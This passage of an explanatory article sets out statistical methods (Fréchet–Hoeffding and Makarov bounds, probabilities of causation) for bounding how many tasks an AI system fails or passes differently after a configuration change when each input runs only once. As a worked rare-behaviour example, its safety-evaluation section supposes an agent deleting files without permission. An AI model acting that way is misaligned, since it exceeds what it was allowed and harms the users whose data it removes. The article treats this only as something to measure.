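# Bounding how an AI system's behaviour differs between configurations when each input can be run only once

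## What is seen and what is missing when each input is run once

Evaluators of AI systems usually compare two versions of a system by their average success rates. These averages show which version does better overall, but not how many individual tasks would end differently after a switch from the current version to the proposed replacement, and in particular how many tasks that succeed today would start to fail. An evaluator who can run every task under both versions can count those tasks. But many of the tasks AI systems now do can be run only once, and then no amount of data can determine the exact number, although statistical methods can confine it to a range. These methods come from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions, and from partial identification, a branch of econometrics.

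A *configuration* is everything about the system that the evaluator sets: model version, prompt, tools, safeguards and sampling settings. Configuration A is the current one, and configuration B is its replacement. An *input* is a prompt, conversation, task or longer episode that the system runs, together with the circumstances in which it arrives, so the same question from the same user a day later counts as a different input.

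Each input has two *potential outcomes*, Y(A) and Y(B), which are the results it would give under configurations A and B. Both are defined whichever configuration the evaluator runs. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to other kinds of data. If success is scored 1 and failure 0, the *per-input difference* Y(B) − Y(A) is 1 when only B succeeds, 0 when the outcomes match, and −1 when only A succeeds, which is called a *negative flip*. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the share of negative flips in a population the fraction negatively affected. The *flip rate* is the share of inputs whose outcome changes in either direction.

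### Why there is no second run

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the obstacle its usual name, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. The missing outcome, under the configuration the evaluator did not use, is called the *counterfactual*.

The problem is much worse in some settings than in others, as two of Holland's examples show. A fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot spend the same year on the old one. Most people would say that they know both outcomes for a light switch, however, because they can flick it on and off. According to Holland, two assumptions justify this confidence. *Temporal stability* means that the response does not depend on when the test takes place. *Causal transience* means that the first test does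 not change the unit enough to affect the next one. Neither assumption can be proved, but few people would doubt them for a light switch in an ordinary house.

A language model answering a fixed exam question is close to the light switch, while an agent handling a customer's refund is closer to the fourth-grader. Causal transience fails once the agent has paid the refund, sent an email or deleted a database under A, because B can no longer be run in the same situation. It also fails with a live user, who has already read A's answer and may have left before B is run. If the system has memory, A's run becomes part of the background to B's, and causal transience fails unless the evaluator can restore the earlier state exactly. Temporal stability fails when prices, web pages or code repositories change between runs. It also fails when a provider retires a model, because A's outcome on today's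 inputs can then no longer be observed, even for a harmless question with no user attached.

Engineering removes some of these obstacles in some settings. In *The Replay Gap* (2026), re-executing recorded agent actions in fresh software containers reproduced 707 of 708 recorded openings exactly. However, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports byte-identical snapshots that still diverged from the live run because they lacked part of the process state. For physical field studies, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) starts the second branch from a digital representation of the observed state, so that branch runs in a model of the world. Simulated customers without memory can face both arms of an experiment, which *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) describes as having "no analogue in real experiments".

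An ordinary benchmark avoids this problem because both models can answer the same questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares Qwen2.5, a small open-weight model, with its successor, Qwen3, on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but Qwen3 gave wrong answers to 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. These changes are called negative flips. By subtraction, roughly 430 questions flipped the other way. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the same update raised accuracy by a similar amount, 3.1 points, with only 31 negative flips (2.6%) among the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved.

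The same count is possible for commercial models as long as both versions remain available. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) ran 900 benchmark items 50 times each on successive models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In comparisons where the aggregate score had risen, up to 8.3% of items had reliably got worse. The runs were repeated because outputs vary randomly, which makes a single flip weak evidence. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found that comparing one answer per model missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. The simplest case ignores this randomness and treats each potential outcome as fixed.

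### A table with known margins and empty cells

Suppose that 1,000 tasks arrive, each can be run only once, and a coin toss assigns each task to A or B, with 500 going to each. A succeeds on 400 of its tasks (80%) and B on 425 (85%). Assume for now that these rates are exact for the whole stream of tasks. Each task belongs in one of four cells, according to whether A would succeed on it and whether B would.

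| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | ? | ? | 80% |
| **A fails** | ? | ? | 20% |
| **Total** | 85% | 15% | 100% |

The experiment gives the totals but not the four cell values, because placing any task in its cell requires both of its outcomes and only one is observed. Many sets of cell values fit the totals, and two of them lie at opposite extremes.

| Share of tasks | No negative flips | 15% negative flips |
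|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 80% | 65% |
| A succeeds, B fails | 0% | 15% |
| A fails, B succeeds | 5% | 20% |
| Both fail | 15% | 0% |
| Success rate of A | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate of B | 85% | 85% |
| Flip rate | 5% | 35% |

B repairs 50 tasks in every thousand and breaks none if the middle column is true, but repairs 200 and breaks 150 if the right-hand column is true. An operator might well feel differently about these two replacements, even though the evaluator's log would look the same for both. The log also fits every case in between, because moving one percentage point from each cell where A and B agree to a cell where they differ leaves all the totals unchanged. The shift can continue up to 15 percentage points, when no tasks remain on which both fail.

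Statisticians call the row totals and the column totals the two *marginal distributions*, one for each configuration taken alone. The four cells together are the *joint distribution*, and any way of filling them that matches the totals is a *coupling*. In every coupling, the repaired share minus the broken share is 5%. The totals determine this difference and the limits on the flips, but nothing else about the flips.

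### What random assignment delivers

It may seem odd that a properly randomized experiment should leave so much open, since randomization is the standard remedy for doubtful comparisons. What it remedies is a difference between groups. If users with hard tasks had chosen B, B's success rate would reflect their tasks as well as the configuration. A coin toss has nothing to do with either potential outcome, so the tasks that went to B are, apart from chance, a fair sample of all tasks, and their success rate estimates the rate that B would have on the whole stream. The same goes for A. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

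E[Y(B) − Y(A)] = E[Y(B)] − E[Y(A)] = 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05

Here E is the average over all inputs. Each term on the right involves only one configuration, so we can estimate the terms from separate groups of inputs. Holland called this the statistical solution. It replaces the unobservable effect on one unit with an average effect that an experiment can estimate.

The share of negative flips does not come apart in this way. With outcomes of 0 and 1, it is

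P(Y(A) = 1 and Y(B) = 0) = E[Y(A)] − E[Y(A) × Y(B)]

The product in the last term is 1 only for tasks on which both configurations succeed. To average it, an evaluator needs both configurations' outcomes on the same task, but each line of the log records only one, no matter how many tasks the evaluator tosses the coin for.

Kallus gives the example of a website test in which half of the users click under the old design and half under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have reversed what every user would have done. Kallus also proves that the data determine the fraction negatively affected only if, within practically every group of users who share the same recorded characteristics, one of the two options always succeeds or always fails. If B never failed, for instance, there could be no negative flips. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, makes the corresponding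 point for software agents, where the success rates of two arms do not determine how successes and failures pair up. *Bridging multiple worlds* (2024) states the result more generally, for any number of treatments and for outcomes with several components.

If B changed the result on every input by the same amount, the average difference would also be the difference for each input. Holland calls this the assumption of *constant effect*. It is false here for pass-or-fail tasks, since the result on a single task can change by −1, 0 or 1 but not by 0.05.

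The average difference and the bounds both rely on two conditions that connect the log to the potential outcomes. The first is *consistency*, which *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) states as the requirement that the observed outcome equal the potential outcome under the treatment actually received. In practice, the log must record the configuration that actually ran. If a server falls back on A's model whenever B's is slow, and the log still records B, then "B's success rate" describes a mixture of the two. The second condition is that inputs do not *interfere*, meaning that the outcome of one input does not depend on which configuration other inputs received, as it might if all runs wrote to a shared memory. Kallus notes that writing the observed outcome as a function of the unit's own treatment already assumes no interference.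 With interference, a task would have more than two potential outcomes, and the four-cell table could not represent them all.

### A range of values and the error in estimating it

Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, call a quantity *point identified* if the assumptions and the distribution of the data imply its exact value, and *partially identified* if they imply only that it lies in some set. In the running example, the average difference is point identified at 5 percentage points. The share of negative flips is partially identified, and its *identified set* runs from 0% to 15%. The flip rate is also partially identified, with a set that runs from 5% to 35%.

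A bound can be correct but too loose to be of much use. For example, a negative flip requires a success under A, so the share of negative flips cannot exceed 80%, but the data allow a tighter limit of 15%. Bounds are *sharp* when they are the tightest that the data and the stated assumptions allow. The interval from 0% to 15% is sharp because a coupling exists for every value in it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces bounds on joint distributions from known marginals to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1940 and Maurice Fréchet in 1951.

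The width of a sharp range depends on the case. In the MMLU-Pro comparison, the two accuracies alone would have been consistent with any number of negative flips from zero to 1,245, the total number of correct answers from the older model. Counting the flips required both runs and gave 365.

A range is sharp only relative to a list of assumptions, and adding assumptions can narrow it. Molinari describes the usual procedure, which is to find the set that follows from the data and the sampling process alone, then add assumptions step by step and report how each changes the set. Readers who reject an assumption can use the range reported before it was added. Kline and Tamer warn against choosing assumptions because they produce a neat answer. This warning matters for flips because the right assumption could produce almost any answer between the bounds.

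The width of an identified set, unlike that of a confidence interval, does not shrink as tasks accumulate. A confidence interval allows for sampling error, which comes from which tasks happened to arrive and which way the coin fell. With 500 tasks per configuration, the standard error of the average difference is about 2.4 percentage points, and with 50,000 it is about 0.24. The upper end of the range for negative flips here equals B's failure rate, which is 15%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points at 500 tasks and 0.16 at 50,000. The larger experiment estimates that upper end very precisely, but the range still runs from 0% to 15%.

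One interval can reflect both kinds of uncertainty. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish an interval that covers the whole identified set with a given probability from one that covers only the true value with that probability. The latter can be somewhat narrower, because the true value cannot lie near both ends of a wide set at once. As the sample grows, both intervals generally converge to the identified set rather than to a point. For example, an evaluator with 500 tasks per configuration might report that negative flips make up between 0% and about 18% of tasks. Running more tasks of the same kind would remove roughly 3 of those 18 points but leave the other 15.

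## Bounds for outcomes that pass or fail

The totals of the four-cell table leave only one number free. Let a be the success rate of A, b the success rate of B, and t the share of inputs on which both succeed. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, write the other three cells in terms of t:

- A succeeds and B fails: a − t
- A fails and B succeeds: b − t
- both fail: 1 − a − b + t

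No share can be negative. So t cannot exceed a or b, and it cannot fall below a + b − 1 or below zero:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ t ≤ min(a, b)

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds for two binary outcomes. In the running example, a is 0.80 and b is 0.85, so t lies between 0.65 and 0.80. Subtraction then gives bounds on the flips. An improvement is an input on which A fails and B succeeds.

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound | Running example |
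|---|---|---|---|
| Negative flips (a − t) | max(0, a − b) | min(a, 1 − b) | 0% to 15% |
| Improvements (b − t) | max(0, b − a) | min(b, 1 − a) | 5% to 20% |
| Flip rate (a + b − 2t) | max(a − b, b − a) | min(a + b, 2 − a − b) | 5% to 35% |

In the running example, the two extreme couplings from the earlier table reach both ends of the range for t. Both ends can also be reached for any other pair of success rates. The inputs can be laid out along a line so that A succeeds on a stretch starting at the left end. If B's successes form a stretch that also starts there, the two stretches overlap as much as possible. If B's stretch finishes at the right end instead, they overlap as little as possible. Sliding B's stretch from one position to the other produces every value in between.

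All three quantities depend on the same t, so the value of any one determines the other two. Kallus points out that with binary outcomes, the average difference and the share of negative flips contain all the relevant information about per-input differences. For example, the average difference among the worst-affected fifth of inputs is 0 if there are no negative flips and −0.75 if 15% of all inputs are negative flips.

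The width of the range for negative flips equals the smallest of the table's four totals: a, 1 − a, b and 1 − b. Here the smallest is B's failure rate, 15%. The range is widest, at 50 percentage points, when both configurations succeed half the time, and it shrinks as either configuration's success rate approaches 0% or 100%.

The lower end is zero whenever B does at least as well as A on average. A randomized test that favours the replacement therefore cannot show that the replacement broke anything, however many tasks the test includes, unless B does worse on some recognisable group of tasks. Otherwise, the test gives only an upper limit on the damage.

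*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that the bounds, though sharp, are attainable only under extreme conditions. Negative flips could reach the 15% cap only if A succeeded on every task that B fails. A real stream of tasks probably includes some that both would fail, such as those with missing files or contradictory instructions, and each percentage point of such tasks lowers the cap by one point. But the log doesn't record how many there are, so lowering the cap requires an assumption about their number.

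The formulas also assume that a coin toss assigns each input to a configuration. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) derives bounds that allow the assignment to depend on the outcomes. These reduce to the classical bounds when the assignment is independent of the outcomes.

### Predicting the difference for a new input

Zhang and Richardson also ask what an evaluator with unlimited data could predict about a single input. A valid 95% prediction interval has to contain the per-input difference for at least 95% of inputs, whichever coupling is true. If both success rates lie between 5% and 95%, as they do in the running example, the only valid interval is −1 to 1, which contains every possible difference. At 85% coverage, the interval from 0 to 1 would be valid for the running example, because at most 15% of its inputs are negative flips.

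Predictions become much better when failures are rare. Suppose A succeeds on 98% of tasks and B on 99%. The result can change on at most 3% of tasks, so "no change" is a valid 95% prediction. A large experiment would still detect the average improvement of one percentage point. Zhang and Richardson relate this to an old distinction between two null hypotheses. Neyman's hypothesis is that the average effect is zero, and Fisher's is that the treatment changes no individual outcome. In this example, the data would refute Neyman's hypothesis, but Fisher's would hold for at least 97% of tasks.

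### Questions about one logged run

After an incident, people usually want to know about one particular run. For example, if B failed to complete a customer's refund, the operator might ask whether A would have completed it.

The log narrows down which tasks can be negative flips. A task cannot be one if A ran it and failed, or if B ran it and succeeded. In the log of 1,000 tasks, this rules out 100 of A's tasks and 425 of B's, leaving A's 400 successes and B's 75 failures. Random assignment divides the negative flips about evenly between the two configurations. If 15% of all tasks are negative flips, about 75 of them are among A's 400 successes, and another 75 make up all of B's failures.

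Dividing the bounds on flips by the share of runs with the observed result gives bounds for a single run:

| Observed run | Counterfactual question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Would B have failed? | 0% to 18.75% |
| B failed | Would A have succeeded? | 0% to 100% |
| A failed | Would B have succeeded? | 25% to 100% |
| B succeeded | Would A have failed? | 5.9% to 23.5% |

The success rates alone therefore give no answer for the failed refund, because B's failures may all be tasks that A would also have failed, or all tasks that A would have completed. The rates are more useful when A has succeeded and the question is whether B would have failed, because A's successes far outnumber the possible negative flips.

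Judea Pearl defined quantities of this kind in 1999 to express how far one event is responsible for another. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2000, derives sharp bounds for three of them. Here, the cause is "B ran instead of A" and the effect is "the task failed".

- The *probability of necessity* (PN) applies to cases in which the cause and the effect both occurred. It is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Here B failed, and PN is the probability that A would have succeeded.
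- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) applies to cases in which neither occurred. It is the probability that the cause would have produced the effect. Here A succeeded, and PS is the probability that B would have failed.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the share of all cases in which the effect would occur with the cause and not without it. Here it is the share of negative flips.

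Write p₁ for the rate of the effect with the cause and p₀ for its rate without. Under random assignment,

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

PN = PNS / p₁ and PS = PNS / (1 − p₀)

With p₁ = 0.15 and p₀ = 0.20, these formulas give the bounds already found for negative flips, for failures under B and for successes under A.

Tian and Pearl obtained their results by linear programming. They divide the population into eight types, according to the treatment received and the two potential outcomes, and treat the share of each type as unknown. The data give linear equations that these shares must satisfy. Linear programming then finds the largest and smallest values of the target quantity consistent with the equations, so the bounds are sharp by construction. The method can also include other information as constraints, such as task features or the partial causal knowledge that *Bounding Probabilities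 of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) uses to tighten the bounds.

The coin toss must have assigned the configuration for the run in question. If the customer chose B, their task may differ from the typical task assigned to B. Tian and Pearl find that in that case, experimental success rates alone place no limits on PN or PS.

### Rare behaviours

Safety evaluations often look for behaviour that occurs in very few runs, such as an agent deleting files without permission. Suppose such violations occur in 0.1% of runs under A and 0.2% under B. The effect here is a violation, so p₁ is 0.002 and p₀ is 0.001. New violations, which occur under B but would not under A, make up between 0.1% and 0.2% of inputs. In a million inputs, 2,000 violations would occur under B, of which 1,000 to 2,000 would be new. B would also avoid up to 1,000 violations that would occur under A.

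An investigator looking at one of B's violations can therefore conclude that it had at least a 50% chance of being absent under A. The lower bound is above zero because B violates more often than A. In such cases it equals

PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR

where RR is p₁ divided by p₀, which epidemiologists call the relative risk. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding a defendant responsible. They consider this a conservative reading of the "more probable than not" standard, because it relies on the lower bound and the true probability may be higher. Smaller increases support much weaker conclusions. In their invented drug trial, 1.6% of treated patients and 1.4% of untreated patients die, which puts the lower bound at only 12.5%, though adding records of patients who chose for themselves raises it to 100%.

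If the two rates were swapped, so that B halved the violations, the lower bound on new violations would fall to zero and the upper bound would be 0.1% of inputs. Anywhere from none to all of B's violations could then be new.

Rare behaviours give narrow ranges because two small sets of inputs cannot overlap by more than the smaller one. If the violation rate is 0.1% in the old configuration and 0.2% in the new one, new violations make up between 0.1% and 0.2% of inputs. That range is 0.1 percentage points wide, compared with 15 points for negative flips in the running example. Whether this is narrow enough depends on the use. An operator planning for the harm may need only the upper bound of 0.2%. For someone who has to explain a particular violation, the range is still very wide, because anywhere from 50% to 100% of the violations in the new configuration could be new.

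Rare behaviours also take many more runs to measure. With 500 runs per configuration, the expected number of violations is 0.5 under A and 1 under B, which is too few for a useful estimate. With 50,000 runs each, the expected numbers are 50 and 100, and a 95% confidence interval for the 50% lower bound would still extend from about 30% to 64%.

General rules for sample size do not help much here. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* that 1,921 randomized and 1,921 non-randomized observations are enough, even in the worst case, to estimate the bounds on PNS to within 5 percentage points. That margin is 25 times B's violation rate. Estimating the difference between the two violation rates to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 46,000 runs per configuration.

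Configurations with nearly equal success rates cause a different problem. The lower bound on negative flips is a − b or zero, whichever is larger, so when the rates are equal, sampling error can push the estimate above zero but not below it. Suppose that A and B both succeed on 80% of tasks, which makes the true lower bound zero. With 500 tasks each, A would score higher by chance in about half of all experiments, and the estimated lower bound would average about 1%. An evaluator who ignored sampling error would report negative flips that the data do not establish. Cheng and colleagues show that the usual normal approximation fails when the rates are equal, as does the standard bootstrap, which measures error by resampling the data. They replace both with a numerical method designed for functions with corners.

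### Tracing failures to earlier steps

The same lower bounds can help identify which step of a longer task causes a failure. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, apply them to multimodal models, which process images and video as well as text. Their benchmark, CADET, divides 10 tasks into 46 smaller ones and contains more than 33,000 questions. A model that misjudges the order of events in a set of photographs, for example, may be bad at reasoning about time, or it may have mistaken where the camera stood. To separate these explanations, Hu and colleagues add the correct answer to an earlier step, an incorrect answer, or nothing to the prompt, and then measure success on the final question.

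Hu and colleagues summarise their results with two scores, which they prove are lower bounds on PS and PN. The S-Score is the share of failures recovered when the model receives help with one step, (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀). The N-Score is the share of successes lost when that help is withdrawn or corrupted, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁. Both are set to zero if p₁ is less than p₀. In one of their examples, supplying the answer to a single step raises final accuracy from 27% to 65%. The S-Score is then 0.38 / 0.73, so the help would have corrected at least 52% of the failures. The upper bound, which the study does not use, would be 89%.

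The scores would equal PS and PN if moving to the better condition never turned a success into a failure. Hu and colleagues do not assume this, and their results justify some caution about what helps a model. On the benchmark's cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 models did better with incorrect answers to earlier steps than with no answers.

Supplying correct answers to all the earlier steps raised average accuracy on cognitive tasks from 41% to 72% and removed 54% of the errors. Much of what looked like weak reasoning therefore came from earlier mistakes. However, 75% of the errors remained in spatial tasks and 72% in temporal tasks. One step usually mattered most, and supplying only the most useful answer achieved 84% of the gain from supplying them all. The most useful step was rarely the one with the lowest accuracy. In tasks with many earlier steps, the step with the highest S-Score accounted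 for 76% of the full gain, compared with 36% for the step with the lowest accuracy.

A high score is strong evidence that a step matters, but a low score is only weak evidence that it does not. The score is the difference between two success rates, so answers that change from wrong to right cancel out those that change from right to wrong. On a benchmark, comparing the answers question by question, as Sheng and Lu did for the two Qwen models, would separate the two kinds of change, although randomness in the output could cause some of them.

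### Customers gained and lost

Matching is not possible with a live customer. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial in which 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no sales agent, an agent called Javo, or an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Twenty of the sites offered some visitors a chat with human staff instead. Each visitor stayed in one group throughout. Conversion was the share of visitors who bought, booked, enrolled or became a qualified sales lead. Compared with no agent, Javo raised conversion by 8.0% in relative terms (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 11.9%).

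Tannenbaum does not publish this conversion rate for each group, but the trial's planners assumed it was 2.2%. The bounds below are this report's own calculation from that 2.2% and the published increase. They are only illustrative, because the 2.2% is a planning assumption and the increase is an average across sites.

| Per 100,000 visitors | Number |
|---|---|
| Convert without an agent | 2,200 |
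| Convert with Javo | 2,376 |
| Gained: convert only with Javo | 176 to 2,376 |
| Lost: convert only without an agent | 0 to 2,200 |

The net gain is 176 in every case. At one extreme, Javo gains 176 customers and loses none. At the other, it loses every customer the site would have had without it and gains 2,376 others. The second extreme is not credible, but smaller losses are easy to imagine, since a visitor about to pay might leave when a chat greeting appears. The trial's low complaint and return rates do not show how many customers were lost, because someone who leaves without buying has nothing to return and little reason to complain.

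If the relative increase is 8.0%, at least 1 − 1/1.08, or 7.4%, of those who converted with Javo would not have converted without an agent. This lower bound does not depend on the 2.2% figure. Converting the confidence interval for the increase in the same way gives 3.9% to 10.6% for the bound.

The comparison between the two AI agents is closer to a choice between configurations, since both used the same interface, tools and guardrails. Among visitors who sent at least one message, conversion was 21.6% higher with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent. Limiting the comparison to these visitors keeps the benefit of randomization, because they wrote their first message before either model had produced any output, and nearly equal shares of the two groups sent one (8.07% and 8.06%). By the same formula, at least 17.8% of those who wrote to Javo and converted would not have converted with the GPT-5.2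 agent.

Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and the study reports no independent statistical review. Interference is also possible on the hotel and rental sites, because a room booked by a visitor in one group is no longer available to visitors in the other groups.

The only conversion rates the study gives for separate groups are 11.26% for visitors who chatted with Javo and 11.20% for those who chatted with human staff. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds need both rates to describe the same population, but these two may describe different ones. The human chat window looked different from the start, so it may have attracted different visitors. Random assignment guarantees the same population only if the rates cover everyone offered a chat, including those who didn't take up the offer.

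## Bounds for scores, times and costs

Many evaluations record a number for each run, such as a grader's score, the time taken or the cost in dollars. Random assignment then gives the evaluator the full distribution of outcomes under each configuration, not just a success rate. These distributions determine the average difference between configurations, but no input has been run under both, so the data don't settle anything that depends on comparing the two outcomes for the same input. This includes the median difference, the variance of the differences and the share of inputs that do worse by more than a given amount.

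These are easily confused with quantities that the data do determine. If the median score is 70 under A and 72 under B, the medians differ by 2 points, but the median of the per-input differences could be negative. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, draw the same distinction between quantiles of individual effects and the more familiar quantile treatment effects, which compare the two distributions. An evaluator can also estimate one kind of win rate, how often B's score on one random input beats A's score on another, because this doesn't require both scores for any input. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022), in *High Confidence Inference on the Probability an Individual Benefits from Treatment*, point out that this generally differs from the probability that B beats A on the same input.

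### Searching for the most informative threshold

*Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) traces the underlying problem to Andrey Kolmogorov, who asked how far the separate distributions of two random variables limit the distribution of their sum. Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982. Their solution also applies to the difference between two variables, because subtracting a variable is the same as adding its negative.

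Write D for the per-input difference, F_A(y) for the share of inputs with an outcome of at most y under A, and F_B(y) for the same share under B. In the form that Kim (2018), in *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions*, gives, the Makarov bounds on the share of inputs with a difference of at most d are

sup_y max(F_B(y) − F_A(y − d), 0) ≤ P(D ≤ d) ≤ 1 + inf_y min(F_B(y) − F_A(y − d), 0)

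where sup and inf stand for the largest and smallest values over all thresholds y.

Response times give the simplest example of the search over thresholds. A positive difference means B is slower. Suppose A averages 13 seconds and B averages 12, but B has more very slow runs. The operator wants to know how many tasks take more than 30 seconds longer with B than with A.

| Threshold y | B takes longer than y | A takes longer than y − 30 seconds | Share certain to slow down by more than 30 seconds |
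|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 8% | 40% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| 90 seconds | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| 120 seconds | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

B takes more than 90 seconds on 5% of tasks, while A takes more than 60 seconds on only 1%. Even if that 1% lies entirely within the 5%, A finishes within 60 seconds and B takes more than 90 on the remaining 4%, so those tasks slow down by more than 30 seconds. Any other threshold for B, paired with one 30 seconds lower for A, also gives a valid guarantee, and Makarov's upper bound comes from the strongest of these. If no other threshold does better than 90 seconds, at least 4% of tasks slow down by more than 30 seconds, so the upper bound is that at most 96% have a difference of 30 seconds or less. The same argument, applied to tasks on which B is fast and A is slow, gives the lower bound.

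The guarantees at 60 and 90 seconds cannot be added to give 7%, because the same tasks may count towards both. Kim notes that adding a second, overlapping threshold and subtracting the largest possible overlap never gives a stronger guarantee than the best single threshold.

Times can prove that B slows some tasks down considerably, even when it is faster on average. This happens whenever more of B's outcomes than A's fall beyond some bad threshold. Overall success rates that favour B cannot show that B fails any task A would pass, because when every outcome is 0 or 1 there is only one threshold to try. In that case, as Ruiz and Madrid Padilla show, the Makarov bounds are equivalent to the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

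### Equal averages and large losses

The upper limits on losses can be very high. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under both configurations. The averages are both 0.5, and the two distributions are identical in every other respect too. An input loses half the scale or more if its difference is at most −0.5. For any threshold y between 0 and 0.5,

F_B(y) − F_A(y + 0.5) = y − (y + 0.5) = −0.5

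and no other threshold gives a smaller value. The upper bound is therefore 1 − 0.5, which means that up to half the inputs could lose half the scale or more. The lower bound is zero, because B might give every input exactly the score that A gives it.

The following pairing reaches the upper bound.

| Share of inputs | Score under A | Score under B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 to 1 | A's score minus 0.5 | −0.5 |
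| 50% | 0 to 0.5 | A's score plus 0.5 | +0.5 |

B's scores still cover the scale evenly, because the two halves have only swapped places. This kind of pairing matches B's lowest scores with A's highest and keeps the order within each group. Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, prove that it always attains the bound on a given quantile of the differences, even for a finite list of inputs.

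More generally, for any loss c, up to a share 1 − c of the inputs could lose at least c. For example, 90% of inputs could lose a tenth of the scale while the remaining 10% gain nine-tenths. The median difference could lie anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5.

Such pairings are implausible for two versions of the same model, since many of the same inputs are probably difficult for both, but the two lists of scores cannot rule them out.

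### Why the limits cannot all hold at once

A graph of the upper bound against d looks like a distribution of differences, but often no pairing could produce it. In the evenly spread example, up to 50% of inputs could lose at least 0.5, and up to 90% could lose at least 0.1. If both were true together, these losses would lower the average by at least

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.29

The remaining 10% of inputs can gain at most 1 each, so they can raise the average by at most 0.10. B's average would then be lower than A's, which is impossible because the two averages are equal.

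Zhang and Richardson distinguish two meanings of "sharp". The Makarov bounds are the best possible at each single value of d, but they are generally not uniformly sharp, which would require one joint distribution to reach them at every value of d. Kim reports that Firpo and Ridder tightened the bounds for several values of d considered together, but that the tighter bounds are still not sharp. An evaluator can therefore quote the bound for one chosen loss, but should not calculate a worst-case average loss from the whole curve.

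Zhang and Richardson also correct the lower bound for outcomes with ties. Where the usual formula subtracts F_A(y − d), theirs subtracts only the share of inputs on which A scores strictly below y − d. The correction makes no difference if exact ties have zero probability, but it matters on a coarse scale such as a grading rubric. Their worked example has three outcome levels:

| Level | Share under A | Share under B |
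|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |

A reaches level 2 on 50% of inputs and B stays at level 0 on 70%. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of inputs must fall from level 2 under A to level 0 under B. The corrected formula gives a range of 20% to 50% for this two-level fall. The uncorrected formula gives a lower bound of zero, which wrongly allows for no such loss. For a fall of at least one level, the correct range is 40% to 70%.

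### The variance of the differences

The variance of the differences depends on the pairing only through the covariance of the two outcomes:

Var(D) = Var(Y(A)) + Var(Y(B)) − 2 Cov(Y(A), Y(B))

The covariance is largest when both configurations rank the inputs in the same order, and smallest when B reverses A's order. These two pairings give the sharp bounds on the variance. A simpler version, which can be wider, needs only the standard deviations σ_A and σ_B:

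(σ_A − σ_B)² ≤ Var(D) ≤ (σ_A + σ_B)²

In the evenly spread example, both standard deviations are about 0.29. The variance of the differences can range from 0, when every score stays the same, to 1/3, when B reverses the order and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. Under the reversed order, only 25% of inputs lose half the scale or more, compared with 50% when the two halves swap places. So no single pairing is the worst in every respect, unlike with pass-or-fail outcomes, where one number fixed the whole table.

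The covariance matters even to an evaluator who cares only about the average difference. If each of n inputs can be run under both configurations, the evaluator can calculate every difference directly, and the standard error of their average is √(Var(D)/n), called the *paired standard error*. In the running example, Var(D) equals the flip rate minus 0.05², so it lies between 0.0475 and 0.3475.

| Design, with 1,000 runs in total | Standard error of the average difference |
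|---|---|
| 500 tasks under A, 500 other tasks under B | 2.4 points |
| 500 tasks under both, lowest possible flip rate | 1.0 points |
| 500 tasks under both, highest possible flip rate | 2.6 points |

If few tasks change outcome between configurations, the 5-point improvement would be about five standard errors from zero with pairing, instead of two. When the two outcomes are equally variable and have a correlation of ρ, the unpaired design needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many runs for the same precision, which is five times as many at a correlation of 0.8. Using the same random numbers in both runs can raise the correlation, but only where both runs are possible. An evaluator who has run each input only once cannot work out how much precision was lost, because estimating the correlation requires paired runs.

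The variance of the differences also affects the precision of the unpaired design when the question concerns only the inputs in a particular test set. The test set is then fixed, and the assignment is the only source of chance. Neyman's 1923 analysis of randomized experiments gives the variance of the estimated average difference as

S_A²/n_A + S_B²/n_B − S_D²/n

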